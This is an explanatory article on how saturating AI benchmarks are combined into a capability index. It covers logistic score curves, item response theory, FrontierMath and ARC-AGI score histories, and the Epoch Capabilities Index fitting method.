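# Combining Saturating AI Benchmarks into a Single Capability Index

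## Why a single benchmark cannot track AI progress for long

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves, so a model that solves 30 of 40 mathematics problems scores 75%. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside organisations also run many of the same tests. Many claims about the speed of AI progress are based on these scores.

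A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public collection of test results, this tends to happen within one to three years. Tracking AI progress for longer requires a composite index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a capability score for each model from its results on dozens of benchmarks. Another is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Analysts usually draw the trend through frontier models only, meaning models that had the highest capability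 score of any model at their release.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation that a developer's chips carry out to produce a model. More training compute generally produces a better model. Better software does too, and Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need only around one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

The best AI models' scores have risen in a nearly straight line on indices that combine several benchmarks. That line could reflect a steady rate of improvement, or the statistics used to combine the benchmarks could produce it. Those statistics are needed because a single benchmark cannot track progress for long.

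### From single digits to over 90% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians after older mathematics tests had stopped separating the leading models. For Tier 4, its hardest part, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field and turned the result into a problem with an answer that a computer can check. When Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Across all attempts, models had solved three of the 50 problems, and even those solutions relied on assumptions that the models had not justified. Epoch AI warned on its website at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

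OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus six points (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the new version, which corrects 12 of the 50 problems and drops seven, leaving 43. On this set, QbitAI reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and, in September 2026, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the Astra score itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

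The old and new scores are not directly comparable. Nineteen of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If no model could have earned credit on any of those nineteen, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was considerably closer to the maximum than it appeared. Some of the rise from 38% to 83% therefore comes from fixing the test. Epoch had already changed the test conditions in November 2025, when it allowed models to use ten times as much text per problem.

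Checks on two OpenAI models found no sign that leaked problems caused the climb in scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern, with 25% and 55%. Leakage should have produced the opposite pattern. These checks predate the corrected set, so they do not cover Astra.

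Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in much the same way. Each task is a small visual puzzle in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no training solved each task. The best AI score was 3.0% in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task in its 2025 contest results, and a system that runs Gemini 3 Pro through rounds of refinement at 54%. By July 2026 the top score was 92.5%.

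ARC Prize had by then moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents into unfamiliar interactive environments (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). Both the model and the harness, the software that connects it to the test, affect the score, so how the test is run determines whether it still has room left. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. OpenAI advertises 99.9%, with a harness that also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests.

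### What goes with saturation

These are fast cases. The most systematic evidence on benchmarks in general comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text-only benchmarks drawn mainly from developers' model reports and highly cited papers. The researchers define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest performance anyone has observed on it. When the top models bunch together well short of the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model can end. The definition of saturation does not use human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

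To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce). They call this ratio R and compute exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and near 0 when the gap is much larger. They classify values of 0.7 and above as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 meet that threshold, and 14 of those reach 0.9.

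The count is less firm than it sounds, partly because it depends on how the study adjusts for test length. A standard error normally shrinks as a test gets longer, and the study reduces this effect by treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is about 0.7 with this adjustment, on the edge of high saturation, and below 0.001 without it. Akhtar and colleagues ran this comparison over their whole sample and found that the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can register high saturation when five models are tied at a low score, which would be better described as stagnation.

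Age and length were the most consistent correlates of saturation when the researchers put all the properties into one regression. Age alone had a modest effect that was not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, against 54.5% of those over five. Longer tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks with more questions and lowers the saturation index for any given gap. Test length still matters, however. Epoch scores models on the 41 private problems of the corrected Tier 4, where one problem is worth 2.4 percentage points and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are three problems apart.

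Several popular safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated like multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks looked more durable mainly because they were younger, at 33 months on average against 49. Private test sets did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private sets, too few to conclude much. Expert-made benchmarks did last longer than others of a comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among those that lasted. Experts also made FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2, where scores rose quickly. Two cases cannot overturn an average over 60 benchmarks, but the developers' reports in the study stop at November 2025, when both tests still had plenty of room for higher scores.

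### Flat at the top and flat at the bottom

A benchmark also fails to distinguish between very weak models. As Epoch AI points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, just as a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. A benchmark can compare models only while their scores fall between these extremes. A few entries from Epoch AI's collection show this for three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. A dash means that the collection lists no result.

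| Model and release date | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | – | 4% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | – | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (high), August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 score the same on FrontierMath, but one scores eight times as high as the other on the competition problems. The collection also has no GSM8K result for any model released after September 2024. Once every serious model passes a test, evaluators have little reason to keep running it, and its line on the chart ends.

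As a model's capability increases, its score on a single benchmark follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The usual choice is the logistic function 1/(1+e^-x), where x is how far the model's capability lies above the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose that models improve by one unit of x every quarter for three years, from −6 to 6. The score rises from 0.2% to 4.7% in the first nine months, reaches 95.3% over the next eighteen, and gains less than five points in the last nine. The models improve at the same pace throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress was slow at first, then suddenly sped up, then nearly stopped.

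The same model can score near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of another. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required every proof to pass a computer check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Astra scored 97.6% on another research-level mathematics test, and neither score shows how fast it or its successors are improving.

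### Two things called an S-curve

People who write about AI also use "S-curve" to mean something else, and mixing the two meanings causes a lot of confusion about trends.

A test S-curve is the path of the score on one benchmark as models get better. It flattens as scores approach the 100% maximum, even if the models keep improving. A driver S-curve is the path of capability itself as developers exploit one source of improvement, called a driver. Examples of drivers are larger pre-training runs, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers. A driver S-curve flattens as the easy gains from that driver run out, and AI progress then slows down unless another driver takes over.

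A saturated benchmark and a real slowdown in AI progress look alike on a chart of one benchmark, but a harder test usually separates them. In Epoch AI's data, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 84% for o3 in April 2025 to 91% for GPT-5 that August, both at their high settings. That might look like a slowdown, but the score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 rose from 10% to 27% between the same two models. The models were still improving, while the easier test had little room left for higher scores. If developers had run out of ways to improve their models, scores should have stalled on the harder test too, even though most of its range was still unused. This check is imperfect, because a harder test may require a skill the easier one didn't, and models may score alike on it for reasons unrelated to a slowdown, but it is still far better than relying on the flat part of a single curve.

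A composite index is meant to remove the S-curves that individual tests produce. It cannot remove S-curves in the drivers of AI progress, and it should not, because those are changes in the capability it is supposed to measure. A straight line on an index may therefore come from one driver that has not yet flattened, or from several drivers, with new ones taking over as earlier ones flattened.

### What "artifact" could mean

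The objection that the method produces the trend combines three claims that could each be false independently: that the trend is smooth, that it is straight, and that it will continue.

A trend is smooth if frontier models lie close to the fitted line, with few sudden jumps. An index might produce a smooth trend fairly easily, because pooling dozens of tests averages out the flukes of any one test, and fitting the line only to record-setting models excludes weaker releases.

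The claim that the trend is straight is stronger, because it means that capability rises by equal amounts in equal times. Whether that holds depends on the units of the scale. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make the same models, in the same order and on the same dates, trace a curve that bends upward. Inferring a constant rate of progress from the chart therefore requires justifying the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

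Whether the trend will continue depends more on what drives it than on the statistics of the past record. Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation naive. A smooth, straight trend could end sooner than an irregular one if its drivers are closer to running out.

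## Why benchmark scores follow a sigmoid in compute and in time

An index infers capability from test scores, so it needs a curve that connects the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the logistic function. With the wrong curve, steady improvement can look like a slowdown or an acceleration.

### From a spread of difficulties to an S-curve

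Suppose that the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks and the capability of models share a scale, and that a model with capability C solves exactly the tasks with difficulty below C. The model's score is then the share of tasks with difficulty below C. As a function of C, that share is the cumulative distribution of the difficulties.

Suppose also that most tasks bunch around a central difficulty D, with fewer very easy and very hard ones. A weak model that improves a little solves only a few more tasks, because few tasks lie at its level. Near D the same improvement adds many tasks, and well above D it again adds few, so the score follows an S-curve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models saturation as capability rising through a fixed distribution of difficulties, with the easy tasks being the first to stop providing information about the models.

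If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the score is exactly

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model with C = D scores 50%. If the difficulties are normally distributed instead, the curve stays within one percentage point of a suitably scaled logistic, so the choice between the two hardly matters.

The slope α depends on how widely the difficulties are spread. If they follow a logistic distribution, α equals about 1.81 divided by their standard deviation, and a model must gain about 2.4 standard deviations of capability to raise its score from 10% to 90%. The curve is therefore steeper for a benchmark of near-identical tasks than for one that ranges from easy exercises to very hard problems.

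Real models also fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. If the chance of solving a task rises gradually with capability, averaging over tasks still gives an S-curve. The curve is shallower because randomness in individual results adds to the spread in task difficulty.

### Steady progress makes the logit a straight line

The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), undoes the logistic function. Applied to the score, it gives α(C − D). If capability starts at C₀ and rises by r points a year, then after t years

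logit(score) = α(C₀ − D) + αrt.

The log-odds of the score rise in a straight line over time, so the score itself follows a logistic curve. If models gain 10 capability points a year, the score on a benchmark whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 10 points goes from 10% to 90% in about 2.4 years. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 4.8 years. The models improve at the same pace in both cases, so the speed at which a benchmark saturates is not enough to determine the speed of progress.

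The same algebra works for training compute. Suppose that capability rises by a fixed amount whenever compute multiplies by ten, so that C = k·ln F + b, where F is the number of calculations in training. The score is then 1/(1 + (F₅₀/F)^(αk)), where F₅₀ is the compute at which a model scores 50%. This is a logistic curve in log compute. If developers also multiply their compute by the same factor every year, log compute rises in a straight line over time, and the curve in compute and the curve in time have the same shape. (Whether compute actually causes the trend in an index is a separate matter.)

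If task difficulties follow a logistic distribution, a logistic path of scores is equivalent to a steady rise in capability, so neither can independently confirm the other. Better evidence comes from checking whether the same kind of curve fits many models, or whether it moves as expected when researchers change the difficulty of the tasks.

### Guessing floors and faulty tasks

The basic formula runs from 0% to 100%, but many benchmarks do not. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25%. At the other end, a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question costs even a perfect model some credit. A fuller formula has a floor g and a ceiling a:

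score = g + (a − g)/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

D now marks the point halfway between floor and ceiling, which is 62.5% on a flawless four-option test. Subtracting 25 points from the score on such a test and dividing by 0.75 removes the effect of guessing, so a score of 40% becomes 20%.

Ho and colleagues mention both complications but fit the simple curve. The table shows what happens when an analyst ignores them and converts scores into logits as if each test ran from 0% to 100%. The models improve in equal steps of two logits. One test has a 25% guessing floor, and the other has a 90% ceiling because a tenth of its tasks are faulty.

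| True α(C − D) | Score with 25% floor | Logit the analyst infers | Score with 90% ceiling | Logit the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26.3% | −1.0 | 1.6% | −4.1 |
| −2 | 33.9% | −0.7 | 10.7% | −2.1 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.5 | 45.0% | −0.2 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 2.3 | 79.3% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 98.7% | 4.3 | 88.4% | 2.0 |

Ignoring the floor makes the first two-logit step appear as 0.4 logits and the last as 2.0, so steady progress looks like it is accelerating. The same progress looks like it is slowing down if the ceiling is ignored, because the last step then appears as only 0.7. The faulty problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4, which may have capped scores at 62%, would have had a much larger effect than this.

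Analysts can estimate the ceiling from the scores instead of assuming one, but the estimates can be unreliable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits several curves to the best score to date on each benchmark between 2020 and 2025. Its preferred curve levels off at 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the curve levels off at 104%, which is impossible, so the scores evidently had not flattened enough to locate the ceiling. The other two figures are possible, but they do not show whether the remaining questions are faulty or just hard.

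### Tests of the curve against compute

Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is an early reference for the sigmoid in compute. According to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Owen fitted logistic curves to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, as a function of training compute. Ho and colleagues summarise the finding as moderate predictability. Fogelson and colleagues also report that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) converted scores on many benchmarks into logits, extracted the main component the benchmarks had in common, and found that it correlated with log compute.

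Researchers often predict benchmark scores from compute in two steps. They first predict a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its compute, and then predict the benchmark score as a sigmoid of the loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this traditional procedure.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests the derivation most directly, because it deliberately changed the difficulty of the tasks. It gave models part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words blanked out, and varied how much it revealed. If the derivation is right, a hint lowers D and shifts the whole curve towards weaker models without changing its shape.

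The results came close to this. The Delphi model family covers twelve levels of training compute, from 3×10^18 to 10^23 calculations, with a single training recipe. On GSM8K's school word problems, Delphi's accuracy followed a sigmoid in log compute at every hint level, and larger hints moved the curve towards smaller models. Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted one six-parameter formula to all models and hint levels within each of several families. It missed the measured scores by an average of 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the type of hint. Separate curves for every model and every hint level, with 42 to 102 parameters, only reduced the error to 1.6–1.8 points. A sliding curve therefore captures most of the pattern, although the formula has an adjustable floor and ceiling, and only Delphi was built to isolate the effect of scale.

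Sigmoids also appear within a single reinforcement-learning run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a sigmoid in log compute fitted the share of problems solved much more stably than a power law. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both fitted the observed range well. The straight line must eventually fail because it would exceed 100%, but the runs ended too early to show where.

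### A near tie with a straight line

Ho and colleagues found another near tie when they tested their sigmoid against a clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. They had chosen the sigmoid because they expected a score to rise roughly in proportion to capability unless the test is much too easy or much too hard, with smooth transitions between these ranges. In the derivation, a clipped line means that task difficulties are spread evenly between two limits instead of bunching around a centre.

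Ho and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a clipped line to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The sigmoid explained 86.4% of the variation in scores (R²) and the clipped line 86.8%. The typical error was about ten percentage points with either curve. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models, each favoured the sigmoid by about 18 points. Both curves used 253 parameters, so neither gained an advantage from being simpler. Ho and colleagues conclude that the two perform similarly well, and I agree.

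The tie is unsurprising because between 20% and 80% a logistic curve stays within two percentage points of a straight line, a gap far smaller than the typical error. The curves differ mainly at the ends. On the logistic curve, a rise from 95% to 99% represents as much capability as a rise from 50% to 84%, whereas on the clipped line it represents only as much as any other four-point gain. Ho and colleagues' data hardly favour either curve, so much of the trend in an index that relied on near-perfect scores would depend on which curve was chosen. Results on harder benchmarks, where the same models score in the middle of the range, reduce that dependence.

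### How the scoring rule changes the curve

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including each answer option, but accuracy only counts right answers. That count can be much more erratic than the model's underlying improvement. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by measuring how closely different scores tracked training compute on each question.

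ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, illustrates the result. When the score was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the score compared the right answer only with the other options, that share fell to 40%. It fell further when the score was just right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

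The wrong options make accuracy harder to predict from compute. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. If it divides the remaining 60% equally, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Accuracy therefore depends on how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with compute, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging does not simply cancel out these fluctuations. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the finding is stronger evidence about small models on multiple-choice tests than about frontier models on open-ended ones.

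All-or-nothing scoring distorts the curve in a more regular way. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 8% of such tasks. At 99% per step it solves 61%, and at 99.9% it solves 95%.

Fogelson and colleagues derive the resulting curve for an answer of T tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. They assume that every token must be right, that errors are independent, and that loss falls as a power of compute. Accuracy is then exp(−A·T·F^(−a)), where F is compute and A and a are constants. Plotted against log compute, this is a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that rises quickly from zero and levels off slowly near 100%. If log compute grows steadily, going from 50% to 95% takes about 1.8 times as long as going from 5% to 50%. With a common estimate of a, halving the error rate near 100% accuracy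 takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

The logit of a Gompertz curve rises about three times as fast at a score of 5% as at 95%, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. The Gompertz derivation also produces an S-curve even when all the questions are equally hard, so an S-shaped path is weak evidence about why a benchmark's scores rise gradually. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a logistic curve fitted best on the multiple-choice MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and a Gompertz curve fitted best on HumanEval, where a program earns credit only if it passes every check. These fits are consistent with the idea that the scoring rule may affect the curve's shape.

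### Forecasting from the first few scores

Suppose that three successive models, each better than the last by the same amount, score 1%, 2% and 4% on a new benchmark. Their logits are −4.60, −3.89 and −3.18, which rise by about 0.71 per step. If the ceiling is 100% and the logit keeps rising at this rate, it reaches zero, which corresponds to a score of 50%, about 4.5 steps after the third model.

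A curve with a ceiling of 10% fits the same scores almost as well:

| Step | Observed score | Fit with 100% ceiling | Fit with 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 4 | – | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| 5 | – | 14.6% | 8.0% |
| 7 | – | 41% | 9.6% |

The two fits differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points on the observed scores. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 4% has a standard error of about two points, twenty times that difference, so these scores cannot be used to tell which fit is better. Scores from two more models would begin to distinguish the fits. Until then, the forecast depends almost entirely on the ceiling the analyst assumes.

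Van Adrichem and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a plain sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, both of which scored near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. A fit can also underestimate performance. On GSM8K, a standard fit to small Delphi models predicted a score for the largest Delphi model that was 13 points below its actual 25.9%.

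Adding the results with hints cut the median forecasting error across the tests from 21 percentage points to 4.3, because even weak models solve some tasks when they see part of the solution. Some of the gain may come from the formula, which, unlike the plain sigmoid, allows for a floor and a ceiling.

Fits are much more stable when the scores cover more of the curve. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of models that practise on theorems, the fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers randomly discarded half the data points. New benchmarks rarely have that much data. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models still score on the flat lower part of the curve.

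### Where the shape fails

The sigmoid describes large pools of tasks better than single tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyses models from two earlier projects and finds that most individual tasks have no predictable relationship with scale. Some scores jump suddenly, some show no trend and some fall as models grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding from this line of work that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Falling scores are a particular problem for the derivation, because the share of tasks whose difficulty is below a model's capability can't shrink as capability rises. Either the fall is due to chance or the task depends on something other than general capability.

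A pool of tasks can also have the wrong mix of difficulties. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are school exercises centred at −4 on the capability scale, and the other half are research problems centred at 4, all with a slope of 1. As capability rises from −2 to 2, the score rises only from 44% to 56%. If all the tasks were centred on zero, it would rise from 12% to 88%. The score on the first benchmark has a long plateau and then a second rise, which an observer could easily mistake for a stall in AI progress followed by a breakthrough.

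Training aimed at a benchmark breaks the link between score and capability, because the score rises faster than the models' general capability. The curve can still look like an ordinary sigmoid. Akhtar and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to a fixed test encourages developers to optimise for it, which would help explain why older benchmarks are more often saturated.

Comparing scores with those on other tests can expose the gap. Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities once from nine benchmarks on which major developers had published results, and once from ten on which they had not, all released in 2024 or later. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the comparison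 showed no clear sign of gaming. With so few benchmarks, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

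## How item response theory scores models and benchmarks on one scale

Exam boards often have to compare students who took different exams. A score of 70% on a hard exam may reflect more ability than 85% on an easy one, so the board needs to know how hard the questions were. Judging that from students' results requires knowing the students' ability, which is what the board is trying to measure. Item response theory therefore estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from one table of results. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea, with AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions.

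### One, two or three parameters per question

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model. Each student has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function. A student with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Every question's curve is equally steep, so if one question is harder than another for one student, it is harder for all students.

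The two-parameter model gives each question its own slope a, and the chance of a correct answer becomes σ(a(θ − b)). Suppose two questions are equally difficult, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. Students one unit above that difficulty answer the steep question correctly 88% of the time and the shallow one 62% of the time. For students one unit below it, the figures are 12% and 38%. The steep question separates the two groups much better, so a right answer on it should count for more. The one-parameter model instead gives the same ability estimate to any two students who take the same questions and get the same number right.

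The three-parameter model adds a floor c for guessing, making the chance of a correct answer c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's variant of the index, sets this floor for each benchmark in advance. Epoch AI's own equation has no floor and corresponds to the two-parameter model.

### The index equation

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

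expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Only the gap between C and D affects the expected score, so a model at 150 should do as well on a benchmark at 140 as a model at 110 does on an equally steep benchmark at 100. Each model has a single C for every subject, which is a strong simplification.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, and WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

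| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at C = 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at C = 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at C = 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The logit of 20% is −1.39 and the logit of 80% is 1.39, so α(C − D) has to rise by 2.77 for a score to go from 20% to 80%. Dividing 2.77 by each benchmark's slope gives the values in the last row, 13.2 points for ARC-AGI and 34.7 for WeirdML.

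According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At a rounded rate of 15 points a year, frontier models' scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in 2.3 years on WeirdML.

The table also shows why the index needs a separate slope for each benchmark. A model at 140 should score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, but at 150 the order reverses. A one-parameter IRT model can't produce that reversal because it gives every benchmark the same slope.

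Once a benchmark's curve is known, the formula C = D + logit(score)/α converts a score into a capability estimate. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150, and so does a score of 59% on WeirdML. A real model's scores can imply different capabilities. For example, a model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML has an implied capability of 150 on the first and 140 on the second. If the two curves are held fixed, the capability with the smallest total squared error is about 148. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because, near the middle of the curves, one extra point of capability adds about five percentage points to the expected ARC-AGI score and only two to the WeirdML score. A steep benchmark therefore has more influence on the capability estimates of models near its difficulty, and hardly any on those of models far above or below it.

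### The original least-squares fit

Nobody knows the curves in advance, so fitting the index means estimating them along with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing, and the average model had only seven or eight. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

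Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which it runs under consistent conditions. Others came from developers and outside leaderboards, where the prompts and supporting software varied.

The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This takes a few seconds at most. The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes add up to 255 numbers. Two must be fixed in advance, which leaves the 253 parameters that Ho and colleagues report.

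Fitting many models with widely spaced capabilities makes the estimate of a benchmark's curve much more stable. If the capabilities were already known, two models would be enough to calculate the curve for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but the result could be far off. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano (high) has a capability score of 138.81 and solved 8% of the problems, while GPT-5 mini (medium) has 141.96 and solved 19%. Those figures imply a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of 146.6. On that curve GPT-5, with a capability score of 150, should solve about 75% of the problems, but it solved only 27% even at its high setting. The two smaller models are so close in capability that slight deviations in their scores greatly change the curve.

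Ho and colleagues also add a penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation), with a strength of 0.1. This keeps estimates finite when scores are extreme. If a model got 100% on every benchmark it took, raising its estimated capability would always improve the fit slightly, so without a penalty the estimate would grow without limit.

The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Swapping the release dates of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would change the trend chart but not their capability scores. The fit therefore cannot create a steady trend by pulling later models' scores above earlier ones or towards a line.

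Some indexes of this type lack that property. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four skills per model from a table that is only 6% full, and it needed extra assumptions before repeated runs gave consistent answers. One assumption is that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, probably improves on the last, with larger gains expected after longer gaps. Benchmark scores can override this assumption, but the estimates for a model with few results will partly reflect it. An upward trend among such models is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the same trend in Epoch AI's index.

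### Why the scale needs anchors

Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. The scores alone therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

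For example, for a model at 150 taking ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97. If we subtract 130 from every position and divide by 20, the model is at 1 and ARC-AGI is at 0.77. The slope becomes 4.2, and the product is still about 0.97.

An analyst sets the scale by fixing two numbers. Ho and colleagues choose WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous sentences, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says it picked these values to put the scores in a convenient range and might revisit them. A score of 150 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores on the scale, which has no maximum.

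Changing the anchors should change only the scale's zero and unit, but the estimates shifted a little when Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as anchors. The penalty is one likely reason, because it depends on the size of the parameters, which changes with the zero and unit.

Choosing different anchors only shifts or stretches the capability scale. A shift moves the whole trend line up or down, and a stretch changes its steepness everywhere by the same factor, so neither affects whether the trend is straight or curved. Bending the line would take an uneven stretch, which would also require replacing the logistic curve that relates capability to score. The straightness of the trend therefore depends partly on the choice of that curve.

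Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change when new results for other models come in. Only the two anchor models have fixed scores, at 130 and 150 by definition.

### From the paper's units to ECI points

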